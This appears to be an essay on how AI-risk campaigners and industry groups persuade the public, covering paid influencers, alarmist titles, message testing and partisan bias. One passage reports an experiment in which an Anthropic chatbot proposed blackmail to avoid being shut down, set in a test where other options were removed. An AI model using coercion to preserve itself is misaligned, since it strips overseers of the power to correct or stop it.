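Some groups that warn about AI also hire popular people to talk about it, as Build American AI does. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that wants to ban superintelligent AI. The videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make with it got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, the YouTube star Hank Green's science channel, and that episode got 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute, a larger nonprofit, has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety, and its application form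 mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

ControlAI told reporters about these payments, which is more than Build American AI did before Taylor Lorenz exposed its campaign. But viewers need to know about the money while they are watching, so a newspaper interview doesn't help them much. The videos do well on disclosure if they showed the sponsor's name on screen, but otherwise they share the worst fault of the videos about China.

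A less obvious problem is whether Green was sincere. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes all the views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and the group that paid to appear on his channel expects extinction. Under Keith Dowding's rule, Green would have been manipulative if he had argued in his own voice for a danger he didn't believe in. But a presenter can honestly explain a view he doesn't hold, as long as he doesn't pretend to hold it. Green says he wants to show his viewers a variety of opinions, and he has also published unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype.

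The Future of Life Institute has also advertised directly to the public, with an $8 million American campaign for government oversight of AI (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?"; 虎嗅网, 2026), an article for Chinese readers, describes an advertisement in which a mother talks about her child's suicide. It also describes a recruitment page where the campaign's public relations firm looked for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to make videos. Build American AI had likewise wanted mothers and other ordinary-looking people.

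If a chatbot played some part in a child's death, the bereaved mother's story gives viewers a reason as well as a feeling, because it is good evidence for rules about chatbots and children. But it is very little evidence about whether a superintelligent machine would escape human control, so a campaign that used her grief to win support for a ban on superintelligence would be using feelings about one danger to raise fear of another. The influencers' script did something similar when it used a mother's worries about her children's data to raise fears about China.

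The closest match to the $5,000 offers is an account by Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist who makes popular videos. In September 2026 she said that a lobbying agency had offered her a large fee to tell her audience that AI was about to destroy humanity. The agency wouldn't say who its client was. As 虎嗅网 retells it, the agency had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look, but she turned down the offer.

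This offer was worse on disclosure than Build American AI's, because not even the creator could find out who was paying. But the evidence for it is much weaker. Lorenz had documents and several witnesses, while Hossenfelder's story is one person's account of a deal that never happened. Blaming a particular safety group for the offer would be unfair, as would blaming Nvidia for the fake accounts that defended Jensen Huang.

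Some agencies may be willing to sell either message. Model Republic identified at least two dozen AI campaigns that the marketing firm Urban Legend had apparently run, most of them helpful to the industry, but three of the articles that influencers promoted were cautious about AI. Urban Legend's old terms promised creators a fee for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up, so creators would have earned more for whatever got a reaction. Such fees encourage the indifference to reasons that Klenk describes, whichever side pays them.

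### Murder, nuclear war and private fears

Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told a gathering in Berkeley how he had rescued a failed video. It covered an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper. The video then got 10 million views.

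The new title had some basis in the research. But many more people see a title than watch the video, and some of them will think that a chatbot tried to kill somebody outside a test. The article on 虎嗅网 points out that Anthropic's blackmail rate of 96 per cent was also widely repeated without its context. Researchers had deliberately removed every acceptable alternative for the model, and in a normal setting the rate was zero.

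Spartz also told The Philadelphia Inquirer's reporters that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". He may well believe that AI is deadly and that a frightening story helps people understand why. On Klenk's account, the test is whether he would have kept "murder" if it had brought in the same 10 million people but taught them less. Only he knows, but the fact that he chose the word because the last one flopped suggests he might have.

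ControlAI's website opens with "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" (ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*). In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say that the risks are equally large. If ControlAI's headline relies on that statement, it is a common kind of exaggeration, in which people make a true claim slightly stronger each time they repeat it.

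The headline also leaves out that experts disagree. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That is compatible with the worries about extinction in the 2024 survey of AI researchers, because a danger can be serious without being imminent. The omission is the same type of fault as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", and probably a worse one, since Anthropic at least gave a number.

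Jacob Coxon's resignation drew a different complaint, that he frightened people without giving them anything to check. Fortune (2026) quoted Lorenz accusing him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and of offering no evidence of specific negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, agreed that Coxon had revealed no secret wrongdoing. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press, while he hears the same people express fear. This amounts to accusing them of insincere reassurance. Lorenz's objection applies here too, because outsiders can't check what unnamed people said in private.

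Coxon could answer that employees often can't publish what they have seen. He was open about who he was and where he had worked, and Evan Hubinger backed his judgment. So he does poorly on the question of giving reasons but well on several others. Lorenz had exposed the influencer campaign about China four months earlier, so she at least was willing to criticise both sides.

MIRI, which wants a global halt to superintelligence, launched an advertising campaign in November. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) welcomed the campaign but objected that its video asserts a threat to "everything we love" without explaining what superintelligence is or why it would threaten anything. Most people already agree that extinction would be bad, so making them feel it more strongly doesn't give them a reason to oppose AI. Another user thought the video was fine because many people have already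 heard that AI might kill everyone and distrust the companies building it.

Breakey's allowance for short formats helps MIRI, since a cinema advertisement is too short for the argument about superintelligence. It would help more if the website supplied the missing definition, but rcc says that it doesn't. The campaign does avoid the fatalism of some warnings, which can discourage people from acting as much as the claim that nobody can stop AI. MIRI's chief executive spoke of wanting people to see what companies were signing them up for "and say no".

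### When campaigners talk about something else

Campaigners can also test several messages and use whichever works best. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On a scale where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

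The post recommends that safety campaigners start with harms close to people's lives. Its author still considers catastrophic risk important, and hopes that a parent who first worries about AI companions will go on to learn why these systems are hard to make safe.

It isn't wrong to find out what people care about, but the advice could lead a campaigner to act like the politician in Gorin's example, who cares only about greenhouse gases and campaigns on whatever else is popular. A campaigner who fears extinction can honestly campaign on high electricity bills too if she objects to them. But if she doesn't care about the bills, and would switch to another subject if it scored better, she is using her neighbours' concerns to get something they haven't asked for.

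Leading the Future's network has done this on the other side. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an advertisement that called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and said he supported investment in technology to "defeat China", but never explicitly mentioned AI. American Mission, which is part of the network, spent about $372,000 running the advertisement before the March primary, and Gober won the nomination. Voters could have found out who was behind American Mission by looking it up, but the advertisement gave them little reason to do so.

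The Texan voter and the resident with the electricity bill are in much the same position. Each may be happy with the campaign's stated goal, but would probably like to know what else her vote or signature is meant to achieve. The forum post sets out its strategy more openly than the Gober advertisement did, but it does so for fellow campaigners, not for the public they want to persuade.

### Judging a tactic by who uses it

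People who notice these faults only in their opponents may not realise it. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) tested this in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions* using nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option or greatly changing its cost. One common nudge enrols workers in a pension unless they opt out.

In the first experiment, 462 American adults read neutral descriptions of five nudges. The researchers randomly paired each description with an example. Two examples had goals liberals tend to like: getting poor people to claim food stamps and getting teenagers to attend safe-sex classes. Two had goals conservatives tend to like: getting rich people to claim tax breaks and getting schoolchildren to attend classes on intelligent design. The researchers told participants to set the example aside and judge the technique in general. Participants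 then rated how strongly they supported or opposed it and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it.

Participants didn't put the example aside. Liberals viewed the same technique more favorably when they had seen it serve a liberal goal, and conservatives viewed it less favorably. The second experiment kept the policy the same and changed only whether participants read that the Bush or the Obama administration had enforced it. Both administrations had enforced it. The last two experiments repeated the test of goals with professional policymakers.

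| Participants | What differed | Shift among the very liberal | Shift among the very conservative | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Goal of the example | 0.62 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| 355 US adults | Bush or Obama | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Goal of the example | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| 48 mayors | Goal of the example | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.079 |

Each shift is towards the person's own side and is measured in standard deviations of everyone's ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.62 would lift an average rating above about 73 per cent of the others. These are estimates for people at the two ends of the political scale, and moderates showed much less bias.

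The officials showed the bias too, which matters because people like them decide what to regulate. Their measured bias was larger than the public's, but that doesn't show that officials are more biased. With only 48 mayors, the estimate is very rough, and it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, a p-value below 0.05. The result of the experiment with Bush and Obama is also fragile. Tannenbaum and colleagues excluded 73 people who already knew about the pension law, and including them raises the p-value to 0.12. The first experiment is the most convincing, and the results of all four are in the same direction.

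In the first two experiments, the researchers also gave some participants a description that mentioned no partisan example or president. These participants' politics had practically no relation to how they rated the nudges (the correlations were 0.00 and −0.06). So when liberals and conservatives rated nudges differently, they were disagreeing about food stamps and Bush, not about whether nudging is manipulative. People with libertarian views objected to nudges somewhat more than others did, but this effect was about a third as large as the partisan one.

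People may be lenient about false statements too. In 2020 Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues showed Americans a mixture of true and false statements by politicians and then told them which were which. Participants believed the false statements less afterwards, but they liked the politicians as much as before. They liked them very slightly less only when the false statements far outnumbered the true ones.

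None of these experiments used messages about AI. Other trials have, including one by the Social Change Lab, but that one measured which harms move people to act. The forum post also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and America, in which reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. This is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people. It doesn't show whether someone who fears AI would excuse a hidden payment for a warning but condemn one for a reassuring video.

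Given the results with nudges, she probably would, at least a little. The effect might be weaker for AI, because opinion about it doesn't yet follow party lines. The Future of Life Institute could point to Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders supporting the same declaration on AI policy. But people can be loyal to a side in the argument about AI without belonging to the same party, and accusations of being a "doomer" or an industry shill give them sides to identify with.

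### Why the criteria shouldn't change

Accounts of manipulation describe what a speaker does to an audience. Noggle's and Klenk's accounts don't depend on whether a message evokes fear or calm, or on whether the speaker is a company, a president or a charity. On Hanna's version of the trickery account, the truth about AI matters, so one side might turn out to be more manipulative, but the same rule would still apply to both.

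Using the same rule for both sides is also more practical. To excuse exaggeration by whichever side is right about AI, we would have to know which side that is, and we are listening to both sides to find out. An undecided voter would learn nothing from the word "manipulative" if people used it only for messages they already disagreed with.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about nudges. Some critics say that manipulation is worse when a government does it than when a shop does, because shoppers expect a sales pitch and can go elsewhere. But a shopper can avoid a trick only if she notices it and another shop doesn't use it. Expecting manipulation may help her resist it, but doesn't make the manipulation more honest.

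We can judge every message by the same criteria and still blame some speakers more than others. An advertisement that hides the danger of smoking could be as manipulative as one that exaggerates it, and still do far more harm. Similarly, we can ask the same five questions about every message on AI and expect more careful fact-checking from some speakers than from others. Deciding which speakers is hard, because people have offered several reasons for being stricter with the other side.

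### What should make us stricter

#### The cost of being wrong

Many people who fear AI think reassurance should face a stricter test than warnings, because a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire may kill you, while one set off by burnt toast only wastes a few minutes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that a researcher may say there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster to express enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept that risk from an aeroplane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

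Suppose that ignoring a real danger would be 100 times as bad as reacting to a false one. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, reacting is worthwhile whenever 100 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is true for any chance above about 1 per cent. A company that wants people to relax therefore needs evidence that the risk is very small, not just that disaster is unlikely. This justifies a stricter duty of care for people who reassure.

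High stakes don't justify exaggerating the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 2 per cent can argue for action by weighing that probability together with the stakes, but she can't then say the risk is 20 per cent because the stakes are so high. That would count the stakes twice. False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning.

The 100 is also an assumption, and the other side disputes it. Andreessen thinks a false alarm about AI would cause millions of deaths by delaying cures. If a false alarm were as harmful as a missed danger, reacting would be worthwhile only when the danger was more likely than not. He would then owe his readers the same careful evidence about the harm of delay that he expects from others about the harm of AI.

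#### Inside knowledge and profit

Inside knowledge is a strong reason to expect more care from the people who have it, which is why California's law on catastrophic risk can reasonably bind only developers. But anyone with access to a company has inside knowledge, including people who warn about AI risk. In September Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, and wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better methods for controlling it. He has access that an ordinary campaigner lacks, so the public can fairly ask him for more detail.

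Profit is a weaker reason for treating the two sides differently. A speaker who stands to profit should disclose it, but that also applies to companies that warn about AI, since warnings can help to sell it, as Serazio argued. Profit also can't explain Pinker's scepticism or every warning. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, which was mostly of academics, 72 per cent of the researchers wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

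#### Money, office and audience

By April 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign cost $8 million. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the safety movement has other money, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to a group supporting tighter rules. Still, the industry's side had a large funding advantage at that point.

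A speaker with a bigger audience can mislead more people, so he should check his claims more carefully. A president should be especially careful because he can also punish people who disagree with him, and a civil servant who hears him call critics of AI policy traitors may take it as an instruction. These are good reasons to judge Trump's posts more strictly than a stranger's.

But audience size doesn't always follow money. Coxon had no super PAC, but his thread got far more views than most advertisements, so he needed to be careful for the same reason Trump did. ControlAI increased its reach about 200-fold by paying for a single video, and its duty to be accurate increased too.

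Having less money than the other side doesn't justify hiding a payment to a popular presenter from viewers, even if a campaigner has to work harder to be heard. Being outspent is a reason to raise money, look for allies and pay the presenter openly. A viewer who believes something false is no better off because the group that misled her had a small budget.

#### Extraordinary claims

Sceptics usually want warnings held to the stricter standard. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, daveshap calls the idea that AI will probably kill everyone "an extraordinary claim with a dearth of evidence". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the website of their AI company, Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world but offer no standard argument for them to answer.

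A surprising claim needs more evidence to be believable, and nothing like human extinction has ever happened. Someone who starts out thinking that the chance of AI causing it is one in a thousand should want strong evidence before she moves to one in ten. That evidence would have to be about 111 times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it isn't. To move her to 50 per cent, it would have to be 999 times as likely. So a campaigner who says that AI will probably kill everyone needs much stronger evidence than one who says that the risk is too high to ignore.

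In the other direction, someone who starts at one in ten needs equally strong evidence, again a factor of about 111, to come down to one in a thousand. People disagree about which claim is extraordinary because they start from different probabilities. It isn't obvious that we should start by presuming that building machines more capable than ourselves is safe, and near certainty of a good outcome is also a strong claim.

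This reason also concerns what people should believe, not whether a speaker is manipulating them. Someone can honestly make a weak argument for an extraordinary claim, so sceptics can ask for better evidence without suggesting that anyone has made the danger up.

### Swapping the sides

One way to find out whether we are judging a method or a side is to rewrite a message so that it supports the opposite conclusion and see if our verdict changes. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz told the American and British governments that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", meaning the black box problem. A warning with the same structure would be:

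> Recent advancements in the AI sector have shown that nobody can ever resolve this issue.

Suppose a safety group had put this sentence in an open letter to President Biden, with famous scientists among the signatories, and sent it to the House of Lords. Specialists say almost anyone in the field should have known it was false. One scientist admits he hadn't proofread the letter and doesn't care much about the point. The group's representative concedes the claim is untrue but leaves it at the top of his social media page for months, and the group apparently never writes to either government to correct it.

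The answers to all five questions are the same for both letters. The invented claim is as badly supported as the real one, because researchers in 2023 had neither solved the problem nor shown that it was unsolvable. The signatories took equally little care, and the group put its name to its letter just as the firm did. Both letters gave officials a false reason. The invented letter produced more alarm than the evidence supported, and the real one produced more calm.

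Readers may be tempted to call the side they agree with overenthusiastic and the other side dishonest, whether they fear AI and favor the safety group or want faster development and favor the investment firm. But if "careless" is the right word for one of the letters, it is also the right word for the other.

Other differences can still matter. Believing the firm might lead officials to drop necessary rules, while believing the safety group might lead them to impose unnecessary ones. A person who thinks the first mistake would be much worse can reasonably say that the firm should have checked its claims more carefully. The firm also stood to make money from lighter regulation, while the group might have raised donations because of the alarm. Each side can examine and dispute these reasons, which don't depend on liking the conclusion.

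The swap works well here because neither version had good evidence behind it, but it works badly when the evidence favours one version. For example, "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking prevents cancer" have the same form, yet a doctor would mislead a patient only by saying the second.
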